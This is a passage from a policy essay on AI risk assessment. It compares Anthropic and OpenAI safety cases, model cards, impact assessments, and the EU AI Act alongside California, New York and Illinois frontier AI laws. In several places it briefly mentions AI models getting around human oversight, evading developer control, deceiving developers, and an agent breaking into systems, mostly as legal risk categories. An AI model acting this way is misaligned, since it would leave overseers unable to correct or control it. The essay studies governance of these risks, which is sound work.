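This access revealed a difference between the two versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research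 is a doubling. The public version suggested that the speed-up was clearly below that threshold, although the company privately considered the question open.

METR's own figures are no more precise. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave 1.1 to 2.9. Opinions within METR also differed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought after reading the October findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. A safety case should not depend on whether an estimate this uncertain is above or below two.

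METR could question a claim further down and still accept that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, because the main conclusion did not depend on that claim. One advantage of a structured argument is that a reviewer can reject one step and say whether the conclusion still holds. METR had been harsher about the February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion on the same subject.

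Members of the public cannot repeat the exercise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and a safety case should not speed up a race between companies. But the redactions leave readers with the claims and very little of the evidence, and METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

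### OpenAI's condition for continuing a training run

Anthropic's report describes existing models, whereas OpenAI has proposed requiring a written argument during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 after a series of incidents involving its agents, says that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complications that make it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

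OpenAI's practice changed considerably in a few months. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, applied risk assessments to models it had deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. By August, it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The British government's AI Security Institute saw a similar shift across the industry. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

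A training run is in some ways a better subject for a safety case than a public release. The developer chooses the tasks, the computers and the staff who have access, so it can describe the context almost as precisely as a bridge engineer can, and it does not have to predict what a recruitment firm will build. The first harm on Tern's list clearly belongs in such a case, and so does the theft of weights during the run.

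Even in this context, a model can have downstream effects, because companies use models to make other models. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI wants to be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers, so that it can undo the effects. If Tern graded its successor's answers during training, a fault in Tern could reach the public through the successor even if nobody outside the company used Tern.

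*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a fairly demanding review process. Another member of staff looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk in a dissent report, and the team running the training must respond. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can read the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them.

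The individual veto gives the head of safety more power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations that the company's leadership could reject, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. Now a single reviewer can stop a run that the others want to continue. But all the named reviewers still work for OpenAI and may be under pressure to keep up with competitors.

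The dissent report also depends on employees feeling free to write one. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the way the company handled and discussed the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and the letter acknowledges that other versions of events were circulating. If the letter is right about that effect, though, the people best placed to find flaws in a safety case now have a reason not to report them.

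An outside body with its own authority would depend less on the employees' courage. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report by British members of parliament, lists regulatory gaps that include independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and a power to stop.

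## What do model cards and impact assessments count that safety policies leave out?

A safety case whose top claim was about catastrophes would not help a job applicant whom a Tern-based hiring tool had rejected unfairly (harm 4), even if an outside body could enforce it. Developers and their customers deal with such harms in other documents. A model card describes a trained model for people who may want to use it. An impact assessment usually examines one system in the place where somebody plans to use it. Both give more room to bias, health and individual rights than a safety policy does, but their inventors assumed that the use would be known.

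### A card for a model with a purpose

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model they release. The paper was mainly concerned with discrimination. The researcher Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could learn very little about these failures from the systems' documentation.

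A model card gives results separately for different groups, and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain the need for combinations with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men who worked in its factories. A hiring tool could pass separate tests for sex and race and still discriminate against Black women.

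A model card's section on intended use sets the card's boundary. In it, the developer names the main uses and users it had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys, and one of their examples is a model "for use on black-and-white images only". The intended use also helps determine which groups the developer should compare in the rest of the card. This is manageable for one of their sample models, which detects smiles in photographs.

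Tern's developer has no comparable starting point. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define uses "as broadly or narrowly" as they intend, which causes few problems when the model only labels images. But if Tern's card gives its purpose as helping people with written work, almost nothing is out of scope, and the developer has no guide to what to test. A narrower purpose would exclude most of what customers pay for. The developer could still put medical diagnosis out of scope, but Tern would keep answering medical questions unless someone trained it to refuse. The card's warnings also reach only people who read it, which may include the firm that builds the hiring tool but not the applicants.

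*Building Trust* (2024) proposes adding a "scope" field to model cards for known problems that the producer cannot or does not intend to fix. In its example, the card for a language model with no protections lists prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what the model reads) as out of scope. This helps customers learn which protections to add. But it also makes the scope depend on what the producer plans to fix, which may have little to do with who could get hurt.

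### What Anthropic measured in September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic organised it around tests of what the model can do and how it behaves, and lists prohibited uses in a separate policy.

The tests in Anthropic's system card cover far more than the company's safety policy. Besides weapons and automated research, the card has sections on cyberattacks, child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias, social stereotypes, election integrity, and agents that criminals misuse or hijack. Anthropic also examines the model's honesty and its apparent welfare. The system card therefore covers the user in crisis (harm 5), whom the safety policy leaves out.

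Anthropic's testing only partly covers the hiring tool. It used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a text does not contain the answer to a question. A good score is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how the model would rank a thousand CVs under a recruiter's instructions.

The system card has no section on jobs, energy use, privacy or copyright. About 27 pages cover the model's welfare, roughly twice as many as cover child safety, mental health, bias and election integrity combined. Page counts are a crude measure of concern, and they may partly reflect what a company can study by itself before a release, since it can interview its model but can't observe job losses that haven't happened yet. Anthropic tracks economic effects separately in its Economic Index, which *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for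 General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes among the ways to study AI's effects on society.

Some of Anthropic's results also depend on the product around the model. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. When testers used it through claude.ai, the company's own chat service, that service's safety instructions improved its answers. Customers who build other products on the model write their own instructions, so they may not get the same improvement.

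### Assessments by whoever uses the system

Governments required impact assessments long before they regulated AI, for example on the environmental effects of roads and dams. AI impact assessments usually begin with a particular system and the people it will affect.

In Canada, federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment under the Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The duty applies when software makes an administrative decision about someone or helps an official to make it, and the senior official in charge of the programme is responsible. The process has several steps:

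- At the start of the design phase, staff answer a long questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data and the decision. They also describe the likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems.
- The answers produce a score, which good precautions can reduce, and the score puts the system on one of four levels. Effects at level I are brief and reversible, while those at level IV are permanent.
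- The level determines the safeguards. At levels III and IV, for example, a human must make the final decision.
- Before the system goes into use, staff repeat the assessment to check that it matches what they actually built, and the department publishes the results.

Canada uses irreversibility to decide how much protection a system needs, whereas OpenAI used it in its 2025 criteria to help decide whether to track a danger at all. If someone is refused a benefit but can win it on appeal, Canada still counts the harm, but at a lower level.

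Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers (organisations that use a high-risk AI system in their work) to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the system. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, and which categories of people are likely to be affected. It then identifies the specific risks to those people, using information from the system's provider, and sets out who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment if the facts in it change. The requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

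ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, is broader and voluntary. It offers guidance to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. Their assessments should consider individuals, groups and society, benefits as well as harms, and foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Organisations decide when in a system's life to carry out an assessment, so a developer could begin during training. But the standard concerns AI systems and their applications, and a developer with only a half-trained model would have to make assumptions about most of the system and its uses.

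Suppose a city council and a private retailer, both in the EU, buy the hiring tool built on Tern. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, and Article 27 requires the council to write an impact assessment because it is a public body. The retailer does not have to write one, even though its applicants could suffer the same discrimination. Private companies have this duty only if they provide public services or use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Act does give the retailer's applicants other protections.

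These schemes do even less for the user in crisis. A public chat service does not make administrative decisions for the Canadian government, and a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the EU Act, though Tern's developer might choose to follow the ISO standard. The schemes also fit mass job losses (harm 6) poorly, because each employer would assess its own system and could honestly report a small effect, and nobody would add the reports together.

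### Why the work falls on deployers

There are good reasons to give deployers much of this work. Raman and colleagues start from the principle, broadly accepted by fairness researchers, that nobody can judge fairness without considering context. Tests of a model alone usually assume a clearly defined use. Speech-recognition software, for example, makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The harm depends on where someone uses the software, and it may be serious if the errors enter court transcripts that judges later rely on.

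Raman and colleagues therefore recommend that each party gather and disclose what it is in a position to know, rather than prescribing what counts as a fair outcome for a general-purpose model. Providers should disclose whom they supply, or at least enough information for outside researchers to work with, and should pay for research into how training decisions affect fairness later. Deployers should disclose information about their users and evaluate their own systems. Nobody yet understands well enough how training decisions affect people downstream, so the proposal challenges the common intuition that providers can secure fairness by choosing their training data carefully.

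That is modest and probably realistic, but information helps an applicant only if somebody acts on it. Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure does not guarantee accountability. They point to a few cases where companies changed a practice after an audit became public. Those cases are encouraging, but they don't offer applicants much protection.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends that an organisation take on an assessment if it has the information or capability to do something useful, or substantially more of either than others in the chain. For the hiring tool, Tern's developer would check before release whether the model rates identical CVs differently when only the name changes, and the employer would check who gets an interview, since only the employer can see that. The Profile also advises developers to keep track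 of important risks that they cannot yet measure. OpenAI's 2025 criteria excluded such risks.

### From a model's answers to their effects

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Laura Weidinger and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed evaluating AI at three layers. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), the capability layer concerns the system's technical features, the human interaction layer concerns people's experience of using it, and the systemic impact layer concerns the wider setting in which it operates.

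An evaluator working on capability could send Tern messages about self-harm, like those from the user in crisis, and grade the replies. An evaluator studying human interaction would have to find out what distressed people do after a conversation, since a reply that a grader marks correct may still leave someone feeling dismissed. At the systemic layer, the evaluator might ask whether fewer people seek treatment once a chatbot is always available. The evidence takes longer and costs more to gather at each step, and much of it exists only after release.

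Good results at one layer cannot substitute for results at another. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because tests on simulated targets can't establish whether real people would change their minds.

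*CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, similarly criticises the field as a whole because most evaluations examine what a model produces in an isolated setting and few follow the effects of its output in everyday life. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes downstream assessment as the most direct way to study AI's effects, but warns that the effects are too diffuse to characterise with much confidence. It also notes that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. A study of users would miss them, although many could lose work to it or have an application rejected by it.

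### Following a cascade

Neumann and Singh add that testing both the model and the finished product can still fail to identify the cause of a harm. In their example, a workplace chatbot built from parts that several firms controlled turned a passing remark about stress into a formal report. Testing the language model alone would have shown a sensible reply to what looked like a crisis. Testing the whole product might have revealed the unwanted report, but not that an outside classifier had triggered the escalation, or which firm should fix it.

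They call this kind of interaction a cascade and suggest tracing how each component changes what the next one receives, for instance by adding a user's history, rewriting instructions or filtering an answer. They also suggest tracing who controls each component and what that party can see. Components can cancel out one another's faults as well as amplify them, so adding up separate test results could make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is. Agents make cascades harder to trace because they may choose their tools during a task, so the chain of components does not exist beforehand.

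A common complaint about this kind of evaluation is that the downstream chain never ends. Neumann and Singh do not answer it directly. Their closest response is to let auditors "zoom in and out", choosing how much detail to examine according to their access, objectives and responsibilities. They compare this to a restaurant, where a chef studies cooking techniques while an inspector checks whether the kitchen follows the food-safety rules. They also offer the method as a complement to testing models, so a developer need not trace every possible product before testing anything.

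This method is workable for a single product. A request to the workplace chatbot passes through a limited number of components before somebody reads the reply or files the report, so an auditor with enough access could record the whole path. The method works less well for deciding how far an assessment of a company like Tern's should extend. If an auditor's access and responsibilities determine how far to look, a developer can shorten its own assessment by arranging to know less about its customers. The method also does little for mass job losses, which don't involve a fault passing from one component to another.

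### Risks that developers write down

Most model developers have far fewer resources than Anthropic, and their cards contain much less. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where companies and individuals share models. They found sections on risks, limitations, misuse and similar subjects in 64,116 cards, or 14 per cent. About 85 per cent of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had not filled in the site's template. Only 2,672 cards had risk text that was not an exact copy of another card's.

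The share of cards with a risk section had been 17 per cent in 2022. Rao and colleagues suspect that it fell because many newer models are adapted from older ones, and their developers reuse the older models' card text. If so, a warning written for one model may be attached to another with quite different uses.

They then used the language model GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk and sort them into seven categories. They compared these with 967 risks from an earlier edition of Slattery and colleagues' repository and 869 events from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of past harm. Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44 per cent of mentions) and technical failures (37 per cent). Those categories made up 27 and 24 per cent of the incidents, so developers were right to worry about them. The table shows the other five categories.

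| Kind of harm | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Apart from the two categories that developers emphasised, the cards and the incidents differ most on malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 per cent of incidents. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning Rao and colleagues quote from a card is that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which is true but doesn't explain how to prevent a scam.

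Rao and colleagues suggest that developers miss such harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. That explanation is generous, since by July 2024 it was easy to foresee that criminals would use realistic fake videos for fraud. It seems at least as likely that developers described the faults they encountered while building and testing, and thought of fraud as somebody else's conduct.

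The study's claim that researchers also overlook malicious use is weaker, since the two figures are close, at 17 and 22 per cent. Rao and colleagues counted copied text every time it appeared, so a few widely reused cards could have a large influence on the developers' percentages. They also used GPT-4o to sort the risks, and in a test it agreed with human classifications 83 per cent of the time. Many of the disagreements involved malicious use and misinformation, although a manual check of the final catalogue found errors in fewer than 1 per cent of entries.

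The incident figures are also a biased measure of harm, because they depend on what journalists report and include events unrelated to general-purpose models, such as a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray. Slow harms are especially likely to be missing, since the gradual loss of office work gives newspapers no single event to report, unlike a deepfake scam with a victim and a date. We therefore can't conclude that researchers worry too much about social, economic or environmental harm from its 4 per cent share of incidents.

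The sample also leaves out documents that developers publish elsewhere, such as Anthropic's system card, so the results say little about the largest companies.

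## What do the EU AI Act and US laws require developers to assess?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now set a legal minimum for what the largest AI developers must assess, though developers otherwise choose what goes into their model cards and safety policies. The EU requires developers of advanced models to search widely for harms to people and society, but gives them considerable freedom to decide that most of those harms don't count. The three states define the relevant harms much more narrowly and cover only sudden disasters. None of these laws requires a full assessment of a model before its training begins.

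### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act uses the term differently from banking, where it originated and means the risk that one institution's failure could bring down others. The Act's definition, in paragraph 65 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has several conditions.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve, so a model could meet it one year and fall short the next without changing. The Act presumes that a model meets the standard if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The words "specific to" narrow the definition further. They plausibly cover Tern's help with a biological weapon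 (harm 3), which a much weaker model could not give, but not discrimination by the hiring tool (harm 4), because a very simple program can discriminate too.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harmful effects on people's health and safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Nearly every risk meets this condition, which has no time limit, no maximum number of causal steps and no exception for harm that criminals cause. The same article defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of an AI system as use outside its intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. That definition would be little help with Tern, which has no specific purpose. The definition of systemic risk doesn't have this problem because it refers to effects instead of uses.

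Finally, the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the firms that build a model into products and supply them to others. One bad conversation with a user in crisis (harm 5) would not be enough, but a fault that recurred in thousands of conversations might be. When another firm builds on a developer's model, the developer has more to consider, because harm can spread through that firm's products.

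### The duties in Article 55

Companies with such models have four duties under *Article 55*, which has applied since 2 August 2025:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
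- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The word "development" extends the second duty to training. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The two provisions are consistent if a company that intends to sell a model must consider what could go wrong while building it, and pure experiments are exempt. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a model that a company never sells but uses every day for its own research.

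The threshold for reporting an incident is much lower than for assessing a risk. According to the European Commission's text, a serious incident includes one person's death, or serious harm to one person's health, if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. Tern's developer might therefore decide that the danger to users in crisis is not a systemic risk and still have to report a user's death.

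### Four fixed risks and an open search

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The relevant chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers safety and security. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic expressed support for the Code, while Meta said it would not sign.

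Under *Article 55*, a company gets a "presumption of conformity" with the Act only by following formal European standards. CSET overstates the benefit of signing the Code when it writes that signing brings this presumption. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But a company that follows neither the Code nor the standards has to satisfy the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying.

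Companies that sign the Code identify risks in two ways. They must always assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

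Developers must also look for other systemic risks. They list risks that could be systemic, using research, past incidents, near misses and any relevant information the AI Office has sent them. They must draw on a long set of examples that includes discrimination, public mental health, privacy, economic security, the environment, concentration of power and the welfare of non-human animals. They then analyse each risk and keep those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

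Harms 4, 5 and 6 should all appear on Tern's first list, but the analysis may rule some of them out. Mass job losses (harm 6) are arguably more likely to remain than discrimination, because only a very capable model could take over much of an office's work. The slow pace of the losses does not rule them out, because Samwald and colleagues treat speed and irreversibility as features that help make a risk systemic, not as requirements. OpenAI's 2025 criteria, by contrast, excluded a harm unless its effects were immediate or impossible to remedy.

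The four specified risks fill some of the gaps in the companies' own policies. Anthropic's has no separate threshold for cyberattacks by users, and OpenAI's framework stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. A company that signs the Code has to assess both. The open search is easier to get around, because the developer decides which risks to keep. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) criticises the Act on these grounds, arguing that it lets private companies make important decisions about what systemic risk means. The developer has to describe its search in a report to the AI Office, so a reviewer it did not choose can ask why it dropped a risk such as discrimination. Outsiders may not be able to do the same because, as CSET points out, companies only have to publish summaries, and only where these are necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks.

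### From light tests to a full assessment

Signatories to the Code have to test a model throughout its life, but most of these tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. Each developer sets "trigger points" for these tests in its safety framework and justifies its choice. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of computing power, a stage of development, a wider group of users or access to a new tool.

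The developer must carry out a full assessment at least once, before the model goes on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, and the Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer must repeat the process if something important changes, such as the tools the model can use. It must usually also update the report for its most capable models on the market every six months.

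Suppose Tern's developer sets a trigger point at each doubling of the computing power used in training, and at one of these points an automated test shows a sharp improvement in biology. The company must then decide whether to examine the model more broadly or deeply, or to bring forward the full assessment. Even before release, the Code allows it to continue development only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable.

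The developer sets its own standard for what is acceptable, but must justify it and include a safety margin. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. CSET sees an advantage in setting these levels beforehand because a company then has less room to relax them close to a release.

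The Code also has some rules on how far ahead to look. Developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. When they review their frameworks, they consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. These periods are short for a harm like mass job losses, but the Code also tells developers to consider current rates of adoption and technical progress when they identify risks.

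Starting internal deployment does not automatically require a full assessment. If Tern's developer used the model for four months before release, light tests might provide most of the evidence for that period. The rule about acceptable risk would still apply, because the Code defines "use" to include the developer's own use. The security rules would also apply, because they protect unreleased weights throughout development. Signatories therefore have to consider theft before release (harm 2), which Anthropic's reporting rule might not cover. They are exempt from the security rules if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

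Tern's break-in during a security test (harm 1) would probably matter most under the Code's incident rules. The company must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death. The duty to report covers a model's whole life.

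### How far to follow a model into other products

The Code's rule about integration appears in a recital, a part of the text that guides interpretation. Samwald and colleagues write that an assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system's architecture and "other software into which the model may be integrated". It should also include the computing power available when the model runs. They reason that all of these can change the model's effects, for example by making a safeguard less reliable.

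An appendix requires evaluators to test the model in conditions that match its expected use, including equivalent tools. Evaluators determine the expected use from products that the developer has planned or considered for the model. They also consider products built on similar models, if the developer knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

This is one of the more useful boundaries in these documents because evaluators can apply it without predicting every possible product. If customers of a rival company already let its model control industrial machinery, Tern's developer should test Tern with similar access. But because the condition depends on what the developer knows, a company that avoids learning about its rivals' products or its own customers' plans may have less to test. The Code partly counters this by requiring developers to gather outside information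 about each systemic risk, and it suggests market analysis as one method.

In its report to the AI Office, the developer must explain its assumptions about how customers will use and integrate the model. It must also describe the model's use in developing or evaluating other models, so the AI Office would learn if Tern had graded its successor's answers.

### Should weaker models' harms count?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, because ordinary models can also cause widespread disruption through manipulation, discrimination and false answers. They point out that decades of research on systemic risk in finance have focused much more on how institutions interact than on the properties of any single institution. A less capable model embedded deep in critical infrastructure could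 therefore be more dangerous to society than a powerful one that few people use.

They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies its risk duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however simple their technology is. These companies' assessments must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, and the well-being of minors and the public.

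Legislators had a practical reason to focus on frontier models, since thorough testing is expensive and the most advanced models are the most likely to create dangers that nobody has dealt with before. California's legislature gave this reason in the findings of its frontier AI law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The legislature wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and accepted that weaker models might need further legislation later. Other laws cover some of the remaining harms. For example, the EU's delayed rules for high-risk systems apply to recruitment software.

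That leaves a gap for products outside the high-risk categories, such as Tern's public chat service. Carey calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the Act recognises systemic risk in models while the harm often occurs in systems people build with them.

The practical argument is a good reason to spare small developers the cost of a full assessment. But Tern's developer has to carry one out anyway, so the argument gives it little reason to leave out a serious harm just because weaker models can cause it too. The EU could keep using the test of advanced capabilities to decide which companies have these duties, but stop using it to decide which harms those companies must consider.

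### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties took effect. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that amendments to the Act have clarified the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models and put it in charge of enforcing the Act for certain systems built on them. That may narrow Carey's blind spot a little, because one authority would see both the model and the product. By early December 2026, the Commission had held the power to fine for only four months, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will treat a developer that makes little effort to look beyond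 the four specified risks.

### California's much narrower definition

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

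- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition requires both the disaster and one of these three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* makes the definition look much broader by listing the casualty threshold alongside the conduct, as though any one item were enough.

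The phrase "single incident" is the main reason Tern's other harms don't count. If conversations with Tern contributed to the deaths of 60 users in separate crises, the total would exceed 50, but the deaths would not come from a single incident. Discrimination and job losses are excluded for the same reason, however large they become. If thieves used stolen weights to run an agent that carried out a billion-dollar cyberattack on its own, the attack could qualify. It might not qualify if the thieves directed each step, because a human would then be supervising the model.

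SB 53 has three exclusions. The first covers lawful activity by the federal government. The second covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to it. Harm from a customer's product therefore still counts if the model materially contributed. The third covers information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot.

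### Internal use under SB 53

The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started training one that they intend to make that large. The main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. These companies must review their assessments when they decide to release a model or to "use it extensively internally", a phrase the statute does not define.

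The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They go further than Anthropic's own reporting rule in one respect, because they can include the risk of a biological catastrophe from an unreleased model. But the company decides how to assess the risk, and the law does not set a level of risk at which the company must stop using the model. The company must publish a report on a particular model only when it releases that model.

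*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose evidence. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims, and policymakers can use the better evidence when they regulate. The report acknowledges that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

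The state could miss cases of Harm 1. If an agent running on Tern entered another company's systems but stole nothing of great value and hurt nobody, the break-in would probably not be a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. The definition generally requires injury, death or harm from a catastrophic risk, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the EU's Code, the developer could have to report the same break-in within five days if it was serious enough.

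### New York's missing clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, limited developers' responsibility for what other people do with their models. Harm inflicted by an intervening human actor counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum called this a narrower standard than California's.

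The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed this clause when it repealed the 2025 text and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Under the new text, a developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. A criminal's part in a disaster may therefore help the developer in a later dispute, but it no longer limits which risks the developer has to assess in advance. This change is sensible because a company testing Tern for help with biological weapons should not have to guess whether a court would call a future attacker's conduct probable.

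New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on internal use are similar to California's, except that developers need the state's agreement to follow any schedule other than every three months. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They also need a current disclosure statement on file before they develop a frontier model in the state, but it mainly identifies the company and its owners and doesn't assess the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

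### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, and is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to have a framework from 1 January 2028 and to hire an auditor every year from the same date, or 90 days after they first qualify as large.

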